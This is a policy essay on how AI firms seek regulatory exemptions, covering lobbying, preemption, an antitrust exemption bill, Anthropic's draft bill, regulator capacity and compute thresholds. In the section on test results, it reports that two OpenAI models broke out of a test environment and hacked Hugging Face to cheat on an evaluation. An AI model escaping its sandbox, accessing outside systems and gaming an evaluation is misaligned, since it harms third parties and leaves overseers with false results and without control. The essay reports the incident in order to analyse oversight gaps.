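A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would place duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Suppose a testing rule delays new models and costs each developer 2 percent of its annual sales. A firm at the threshold would lose $10 million a year, and a firm with $20 billion in sales would lose $400 million. If lobbying raised the larger firm's chance of an exemption by 5 percentage points, the lobbying would be worth $20 million to that firm in the first year alone, so the firm could have reason to lobby even if no other developer contributed.

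Campaign spending looks modest compared with these stakes. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, reports, citing a late-September New York Times count, that top AI companies had spent at least $55.7 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That is about 14 percent of what the larger firm in the example would lose in one year.

AI companies and investors also fund opposing sides. Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes candidates who favour strict state rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The industry's total political spending therefore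 shows how much AI policy matters to the firms, but not how hard they are pressing for exemptions.

### Different firms want different exemptions

In 2025 the largest firms mostly wanted less regulation. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all argued for a federal standard that would override state AI laws (Insurance Journal, 2025). By June 2026 some of them were asking for federal rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. The next week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's proposal included fines that would be tied to a firm's global revenue and rise with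 repeated violations (Quartz, 2026).

Some in the industry did not welcome this. David Sacks, the investor who led the White House's 2025 campaign to override state laws, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue driving licences in the US. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

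Some executives may have changed their minds because the government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes executives who thought this improvised oversight was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. A firm that faces unpredictable officials may prefer a written law, even a fairly strict one, because the law also makes clear what is not regulated.

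The table lists the exemptions that other parts of the industry have reason to want, given their business. The evidence of actual lobbying is clearest for the labs and the chipmakers.

| Group | Exemption it has reason to want | Who in the industry might object |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Freedom from state rules, and from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety | Smaller rivals outside the agreements |
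| Chipmakers | Sales to China without export limits | US labs that compete with Chinese developers |
| Cloud companies | No duty to check what customers do on rented computers | Labs that would have to do more checking themselves |
| App builders | Duties that fall only on the developer of the underlying model | Labs |
| Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models | No duty to monitor use or keep safeguards in place | Labs that sell access to closed models and have to comply |

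Ball points out that open-weight developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards, often cheaply. Without an exemption, a monitoring duty would therefore effectively ban open models at the frontier. But an exemption would cover the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks in 2025, and said this could change.

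The dispute over chip exports shows how one part of the AI industry can win while another loses. The chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, lobbied congressional leaders to strip export limits proposed by Senator Jim Banks from the annual defence bill, according to Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights ‘America First’ export control proposal*. In July 2026, three proposals to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China looked likely to enter the Senate's next defence bill, according to an article on Banks's website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks was among the senators pressing for them, and that same month he sponsored an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Both positions are consistent for a senator whose main concern is China, but the first restricts chipmakers and the second favours labs.

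Despite these divisions, groups can back each other's exemptions as long as the burden falls on the public. The labs could accept a loophole for chip sales in return for an antitrust exemption if they thought Chinese competition mattered less. Such a trade is harder between labs and app builders, because a duty that app builders escape is likely to land on the labs.

### Freedom from state law

The firms' largest request so far has been for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. If Congress overrides state AI rules without writing its own, it exempts the firms from regulation they would otherwise face.

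Two attempts in Congress to block state AI laws failed in 2025. The Senate rejected the first, a ten-year moratorium, by 99 votes to 1, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. Late in the year, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, though neither chamber's version contained one and his side had published no text. MeriTalk reported that more than 280 state lawmakers, including Republicans, objected. Parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers did too, according to *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, also by MacKenzie, who works for an advocacy group that opposed the measure. Lawmakers on the defence committees also resisted, and Scalise dropped it.

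These defeats count against the idea that rich firms simply get the policies they pay for. But preemption has unusual opponents. It takes away state lawmakers' power to legislate, and those lawmakers already have staff, titles and access to the press. An exemption inside a federal testing law would take nothing from them, so the preemption fights are weaker evidence about who would actively oppose a change to a definition.

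Preemption came up again in June 2026 with the House draft. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

### An exemption from antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, so two labs that agreed to hold back a dangerous model could face a lawsuit. Ball noted that even sharing safety information risks breaking the law, and suggested that a third party could pass it between firms.

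On 13 July 2026 Banks and Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, submitted an amendment to the defence bill that would exempt both kinds of cooperation (Congressional Record, 2026). Firms could share information and help one another with defined risks, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over an AI system, AI that improves itself dangerously, and theft by foreign adversaries. They could also coordinate on delaying or limiting the training or release of AI if they first sent the Attorney General written notice naming the risk and the planned restriction. A firm that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely for safety.

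The conditions on joint delays are looser than they first appear. The firms must notify the Attorney General, but they don't need approval. The clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies to information sharing but not to joint delays. The amendment would also keep the notices from public disclosure, so a smaller rival might never see them. Opponents of refinery exemptions have the same problem with EPA's confidential appendices. The burden of proof would matter only if somebody found out about the agreement and sued.

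Two labs might agree to delay new models for safety or for profit. Suppose each would earn $10 billion next year if both released their models now. If only one waited, it would earn $6 billion and its rival $13 billion, so neither would wait alone. If both waited, each would earn $9 billion, and they might accept that loss to avoid a disaster. An exemption would let them make that agreement. Now suppose each would earn $11 billion if both waited, because they could keep selling old models and put off the cost of training new ones. They would then want to agree even if the new models were perfectly safe. An official who sees only the labs' notice can't tell the two cases apart, but a delay that lowers their profits is better evidence of a safety motive than one that raises them.

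Ten days later the senators introduced the idea as a separate bill. In a press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), they presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. They stressed that the bill forbids price-fixing, and they did not mention joint delays. The release quoted 16 supporters, and Google was the only frontier developer among them. The others included software trade groups, the conservative Heritage Foundation, and AI safety groups such as Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This resembles Yandle's coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, except that here the people with moral reasons support an exemption.

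In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one that would let them slow development together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration saw the broader request as an attempt by the leading firms to protect themselves from competition.

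Whether a slowdown would protect the leading labs depends on who takes part. If three of them pause for six months and a fourth lab does not, the fourth catches up. An agreement among the leaders would therefore do little to protect them from competitors unless the laggards joined or the government restricted the laggards too. The administration's charge is stronger against a slowdown combined with a licensing system that newcomers struggle to get through.

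Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, rejects the whole approach in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that firms can share safety information without permission to collude, and that a cartel would weaken the pressure of lawsuits. She also thinks companies can control new regulatory regimes much more easily than old ones. She wants many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private citizens who can sue, so that firms can't escape the law by capturing one federal agency.

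Lawsuits deter a firm less when a disaster would cost more than the firm is worth. A firm worth $500 billion would bear at most 5 percent of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster. Teachout answers that investors won't fund products that carry such liability. But investors can't lose more than they put in, so they also have reason to take too much risk with other people's safety.

Ball, by contrast, would protect developers from suits over their customers' misuse if the developers opt in to private certification and meet a higher standard of care. This new exemption would give firms a reason to seek a looser standard, since a cheaper certificate would bring the same protection. Ball's plan lets several certifiers compete but includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

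### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long seen as the safety-promoting lab, was on the defensive.

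The draft would let the government ask a federal judge to block a model that posed an imminent threat. According to Wilkins's summary of Politico's account, the threat would have to be death or serious injury to at least 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a huge cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. An independent monitor that found such a threat would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would decide whether to go to court.

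Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought it arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was, and that Anthropic's business interests had influenced it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry".

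Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft put ideas that Anthropic had advocated for months into legislative language but did not contain everything the company wanted, and that Amodei's more recent proposals for slowing development were too new to include. Cimino defended the role of the courts because officials could abuse the substantial power to halt a model, but agreed that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He said the draft preserved state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and promised to make clearer that states could also regulate independent evaluators and a lab's ability to shut down its models.

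Mowshowitz was not satisfied because he thought that with frontier AI the government should stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, since some mistakes can't be undone. He also objected that the developer would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information inside the lab.

Cimino said that the 50-person threshold came from California law and that Anthropic was open to changing it. But California's law mainly requires developers to disclose and report information, while the draft uses the threshold to determine whether the government can stop a model. Under the draft, officials could not use the new power against a model likely to kill 40 people and cause $900 million in damage. Cimino noted that the government would keep its other powers, including export controls.

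A firm that wanted light rules for itself could have written such a draft, and so could a firm that wanted a strict law but thought Congress would not pass one. Cimino mentioned members of Congress who are reluctant to support any AI law that doesn't also constrain regulation. The sponsor of the smoke filter bill faced the same problem when he exempted bakeries to win votes. But sponsors usually ask for more than they expect to get and concede later, whereas Anthropic put its concessions in the opening text. Mowshowitz similarly argues that an early draft anchors the negotiations. The early concessions somewhat favour the critics' reading, but they don't show what the company intended.

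The company said it would revise the draft within four days of Politico's story. Opponents could object because they had seen the text, which they often can't see at this stage. But private drafting doesn't always exclude them. In September, Semafor reported that both labs and advocacy groups were commenting on an unpublished Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune.

### Users, client industries and the public

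The benefits of AI exemptions are less concentrated than the small number of labs suggests. More than a billion people use AI, and hospitals, banks and software companies buy it. If an exemption made AI worth an extra $2 a year to each of a billion users, they would gain $2 billion in total, but none of them would lobby for $2. However, a lab can reach its users through its product at almost no cost, which most lobbies can't do with the people they benefit.

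Client industries already have trade associations. The Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to share information about security threats, supported the antitrust bill and said the bill's benefits would extend far beyond AI companies. Politicians can defend an exemption in public more easily when it has such allies than when it helps only a few labs.

The possible harm is shared even more widely. Suppose an exemption adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, which is less than the users' $2 billion gain and comes to about 12 cents for each of 8 billion people. If the added chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $100 billion a year, or fifty times the users' gain, but still only about $12 per person. Each person therefore has little at stake whether the exemption is sensible or reckless, and nobody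 can measure the probability that determines which it is.

This arithmetic leaves out how people feel about the risk. In 2025 about half of American adults told pollsters they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Stigler's argument about voting suggests that such concern will have little effect if it stays mild, but that politicians can give it more influence by taking it up. Some politicians have begun to do so. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Sanders and Casar released their bill to ban superintelligence the same month.

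Organised opponents of wider exemptions also have money, but some of it comes from the industry they want to regulate. Anthropic gave a pro-regulation group $20 million, more than a parents' association could easily raise. Such a donor might lose interest once Congress passed a law it found acceptable. Opposition would then be weakest in the years after the law took effect, when officials would be deciding what the exemptions covered.

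### Where AI fits in Wilson's table

AI as a whole doesn't belong in any one of Wilson's four categories, but particular proposals do.

| Proposal | Who gains | Who loses | Wilson's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition that frees one lab's product from testing | One firm | Everyone, through a slightly higher risk | Client politics |
| Overriding state AI laws | A few large firms | State lawmakers and the people their laws protect | Interest-group politics |
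| Lifting limits on chip sales to China | A few chipmakers | US labs, and the public if the chips help a hostile army | Interest-group politics |
| Leaving everyday AI tools legal under a ban on superintelligence | Users and client industries | Everyone, if dangerous systems can qualify as tools | Majoritarian politics |
| Ending an exemption that labs already use | Everyone, through a lower risk | A few labs | Entrepreneurial politics |

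Supporters of a strict law should worry most about the case in the first row, because it has one determined beneficiary and no obvious opponent. Even there, a rival lab that still had to run the tests would have reason to object if it learned of the change.

How often rivals would object depends on whether labs see regulation mainly as a burden or as a barrier to competitors. Critics of the labs suspect they see it as a barrier. A leaked draft of a Trump executive order, described in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Nick Gillespie, writing in Reason in June 2026, recalled Mark Zuckerberg admitting in 2018 that a large company like Facebook has the resources to follow extra rules, while a new one may struggle. AI testing is also harder for smaller companies to afford. If compliance costs $20 million a year,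 that is 4 percent of revenue for a firm with $500 million in sales and 0.1 percent for a firm with $20 billion.

The other view is that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out rivals, and mostly want fewer rules for everybody. The campaigns of 2025 fit this view, since Meta, OpenAI and Google all asked Congress to remove state rules that would also have burdened smaller competitors. Executives have complained about improvised federal controls, which could explain the change in 2026 without any motive to shut out rivals. The House draft would also exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so the rivals it burdened would be middle-sized firms rather than start-ups.

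If large labs see regulation as a barrier to rivals, they are likely to fight exemptions for smaller and open-weight developers, which would give the strict law powerful defenders. If they see it as a burden, they are likely to seek exemptions for themselves and have little reason to oppose anyone else's. Their position on the $500 million threshold would help show which view they hold. A lab that wanted to keep rivals out would ask Congress to lower it, while one that wanted relief would leave it alone and ask for fewer duties above it.

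## Frontier AI: who would decide, and what they would know

Many of the exemptions that labs might want would require an official to decide whether a model or a company qualified. In the European Union, that official would usually work at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, Congress has not yet given any official this authority.

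### The bodies that would decide

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and order developers to fix problems or withdraw a model (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

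The nearest American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that tests models companies choose to share. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law.

Three bills in Congress would create a stronger regulator in the same department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The table adds the EU law and Anthropic's draft.

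| | Who tests the models | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | The Commission |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, which must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator |
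| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the government's request |

Under the MONITOR Act, officials would decide on every release case by case, so labs would have the same advantage in appeals as refineries that petition EPA. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An informal system gives outsiders even less to challenge, because they have no published standard for judging when officials have been lenient.

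The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much it puts into developing them. A generous limit for one company would in effect exempt it, even if the law listed no exemptions. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so leniency could come from the organisations that check the models.

The choice of department also matters. The Commerce Department promotes American business as well as regulating some of it, so its officials have a reason to value a lab's sales. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have no duty to promote exports but would deal constantly with one industry, as the farm committees in Congress do.

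### Staff, money and pay

When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the unit that uses them had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In September eight research groups asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. AI Founders (2026), in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, expects a team of 36 to act mostly on complaints rather than check companies systematically.

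A company that nobody checks is exempt in practice. The firm with $20 billion in sales in the earlier example would save $400 million a year by ignoring a testing rule and would risk a fine of up to $600 million. The fine alone would justify complying only if the chance of getting caught were above two in three, which is a high detection rate to expect from 36 people. The Commission can also withdraw a model from the European market, which is a stronger threat, but it may hesitate to do so because European customers would lose the model too.

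CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

Low pay makes such bodies harder to staff. The top salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people get such offers, but an experienced researcher can usually earn several times a regulator's salary at a lab. Agencies therefore depend on people who accept lower pay for the sake of the work, or who plan to move to a lab later.

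### Whose test results

When EPA judged refineries, it at least knew which figures it lacked. An AI regulator may not know that a danger exists until someone tests for it, and at first only the developer has the model.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Act may not have covered the incident. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. That exemption probably seemed harmless when lawmakers thought of testing as something that happens safely inside a company. Because the models have changed, it now covers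 more danger without anyone having to widen its text.

Test results that a developer supplies can mislead even when every number is true. Suppose a dangerous model fails a certain test 70 percent of the time. It has a 30 percent chance of passing if a regulator runs the test once, but an 83 percent chance if a lab runs it five times and reports the best result. The lab's staff may do this honestly, adjusting the test after each failure in the sincere belief that the earlier runs had gone wrong. A regulator would therefore need to know about every run, or do its own.

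A regulator that does its own tests must also be willing to share the results. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither side can yet point to a finding that changed, but an official would need the same secrecy to hide evidence for a firm.

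Some writers conclude that such regulators should not exist. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that agencies can't gather the information they would need about a fast-moving technology, and that the largest technology companies will shape the rules. Dickinson prefers that courts apply general law, such as the law on fraud and injury. Lawsuits have an advantage in getting information, because a court can force a company to hand over internal documents. But a court usually acts after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a disaster.

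### Studies of industry influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) was the first detailed study of capture in AI policy. They interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influenced American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues politicians discuss, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Nine mentioned companies' control of information, seven the industry's prestige, and seven its influence on the media. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews show what the experts believed in 2024, before the current bills existed, but they can't show how much any of these channels changed a policy.

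Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for agenda-setting in public statements. She analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and grouped the statements into themes. Senators repeatedly adopted the industry's claims that AI would bring enormous benefits and that nobody could stop its development. They also tended to drop the industry's qualifications. For example, Altman told them that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but a senator later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

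Some of the testimony amounted to a request for an exemption. An IBM executive asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself, which would leave developers of general models mostly free of duties.

Leach's evidence is suggestive, but she doesn't report that a second person checked her coding. She says that ten witnesses came from industry but gives the total as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so the industry share was between 48 and 63 percent. Senators may also have held these views before the hearings, and the views did not last everywhere in Congress. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development, but by December 2026 House members of both parties were backing a bill that would let officials limit its pace.

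In the third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They kept the 2,664 comments that were long enough to be substantive and did not come from mass campaigns. They used a language model to identify every source those comments cited, after testing the method on comments they had marked by hand.

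Companies' comments cited fewer sources than those of any other type of organisation, which is evidence against the idea that companies win by flooding officials with technical material. For comments of the same length, universities, public bodies, campaign groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as companies, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

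Companies were not reliably more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 percent of all self-citations, and those 38 included campaign groups and universities as well as companies. But when companies did cite their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

These results are evidence against one route to capture, but they have little bearing on the others. A lab's most valuable information is its unpublished test results, which it can describe to officials in a meeting without citing anything. Tran and colleagues note that the industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Open consultations may therefore be where companies least need to make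 their case.

Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. Ball points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and other well-organised groups. They might press a regulator to restrict AI in their own fields, which would narrow exemptions there for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Governments as customers

So far, firms have sought exemptions and officials have granted them, but with AI, governments often want the exemption themselves. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes a similar exception for defence and national security. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. White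 House guidance on federal agencies' use of AI excludes national security systems.

A defence ministry has no free-rider problem, because it already has a budget, a staff and a seat in the cabinet. Its exemptions are also hard to oppose, because much of the exempt activity is secret, so outsiders can't tell how large it is.

The EU's exclusion depends heavily on the word "exclusively". A model that a lab sells to both an army and hospitals still has to meet the civilian rules. But a separate version made only for the army could be exempt, even if its capabilities were almost the same. The events of July 2026 suggest a further difficulty, because a model can do harm during testing, before it has any customers. An exemption that seems reasonable for battlefield use makes less sense for the risk that a model escapes from the developer's computers.

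A government that depends on a lab for its defence may also hesitate to punish the lab for breaking civilian rules. But as a large customer, a defence ministry can demand access and testing that a small regulator can't, by making them a condition of the contract, and its security staff may understand the risks better than civilian inspectors do. Whether the purchase weakens or improves oversight depends on whether the ministry shares what it learns with the regulator.

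### Rivalry between states

Governments also hear that an exemption is necessary because a rival country will not hold its own firms back. In the hearings Leach studied, an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia urged senators to weigh security concerns against preserving America's lead. The European Commission had not decided by September whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because doing so might hurt Europe if other countries did not follow.

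The argument for exempting American labs from testing to stay ahead of China is sometimes right. Suppose a testing rule delays each American model by three months. If American labs are two months ahead of Chinese ones, the rule puts them a month behind. If they are twelve months ahead, they keep a nine-month lead and don't need an exemption to stay ahead. China might also respond to an American exemption by dropping its own three-month tests. The gap would then be the same as when both countries tested, but neither country's models would be tested.

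An official deciding on an exemption can rarely check which case applies, because the size of the lead depends on models that the rival hasn't released. A refinery has to show hardship, and its claim weakens if its finances improve. A lab that makes a claim about China doesn't have to provide figures, and the claim is just as persuasive for the next exemption. The claim also gives politicians who might otherwise resist the labs a patriotic reason to agree. Rivalry can lead to stricter rules too, such as limits on chip exports, but those mostly restrict what the other country can buy.

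An agreement between the rivals would weaken the argument, but the talks of 2026 made little progress towards one. Axios reported that after a summit in September the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither country promised to test its models or limit its exemptions. The incident channel could still be useful, since each government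 would learn something about the other's failures.

The EU and 20 other countries have tried to go further by backing a proposal from Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, but the US government opposes international regulation. Countries without a leading lab have little power to enforce such plans. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on their findings, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated.

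### What could hold exemptions back

Independent evaluators could supply the information that regulators lack. In September a group of campaign organisations asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits, arguing that neither the public nor lawmakers had any "meaningful insight" into what the models can do (ARI, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff, the MONITOR Act's sponsor, called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

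Who pays the auditors matters a great deal. Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A lab could still decline to rehire an evaluator whose results it disliked.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. As an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random for some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator could adopt all three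 changes for AI labs, though they might work less well because what an AI model might do is harder to measure than pollution.

Several regulators can also oversee the same company, so a lab that won over one would still have to satisfy the others. None of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, whereas the House draft in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California already has a frontier AI law, SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state carries it out will matter around the world.

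The benefit of having several regulators depends on whether each one investigates independently. If three regulators each have a 60 percent chance of spotting a problem and work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is about 94 percent. If all three rely on the same report from the lab, the chance stays at 60 percent. The EU's complaint system gives regulators another source of information, because it includes a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers.

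The scholars whom Schwab and colleagues review disagree about whether strict rules in one place protect people elsewhere. Some think a developer can give European customers full safety documents and everyone else the minimum, since the model itself stays the same. Others answer that the EU's code of practice for these models requires safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country. An American exemption from paperwork would therefore be worth more to a lab than an exemption from a safety measure it had to build for Europe anyway.

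Finally, there are few firms to watch. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act said it covers only a "handful" of companies. By comparison, the FDA handles about 2,700 device submissions a year under its lighter route. If ten developers fell under the strictest rules, even the AI Office could assign three or four of its 36 people to each, and an office with a staff of 160 could assign 16.

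But officials who watch one company for years may come to share its view of the risks. Government evaluators who worked inside labs under the SAFE AI Act would be especially likely to do so. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at power plants but limits how long each can stay at the same site.

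## Frontier AI: where the exempt categories would be drawn

Even a regulator with enough staff and good information can act only on the systems its law covers. Anything outside the law's definitions is exempt, just as hospitals may flush most medicines because few count as hazardous waste. AI laws define which systems they cover by how much computation went into training a model, what the model is for, or what it can do.

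| Line | What it measures | How a developer could end up on the exempt side | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The arithmetic used to train the model | Train more efficiently, or train a small model on a large one's answers | Chip sellers and cloud companies, if they have to report |
| Intended use | The purpose the developer states | Describe the product as a narrow tool and let customers find other uses | Customers, and the people their decisions affect |
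| Capability | Results on tests | Choose a harder test, or test the model without its usual tools | The developer's staff and any outside evaluators |

### Training computation

Computation thresholds classify AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California now uses the same figure, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Gupta and Reddie (2026) explain in *The LLM Mirage* that such thresholds are appealing because officials can trace computation through chip sales, licences and data centres, but can seldom observe how people intend to use a model.

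The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose a model needs *C* operations today, the threshold is *T*, and better methods divide the computation needed by *g* each year. An equally capable model then reaches the threshold after this many years:

log(*C* / *T*) / log(*g*)

If *g* is 3, a model at nine times the threshold is matched by one at the threshold after two years, and a model at 100 times the threshold after about 4.2 years, even if no developer evades the rule. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would bring each date forward by about 2.1 years.

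A developer can also deliberately stay below a training-compute threshold. One way is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a larger one. Suppose the large model took 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one 5 × 10²⁴. Under a 10²⁵ threshold, the small model is exempt unless the law also counts the large model's computation, and a regulator might settle that question in a footnote to its guidance. Another way is to have a smaller model use more computation on each question, since a training threshold doesn't count computation during use.

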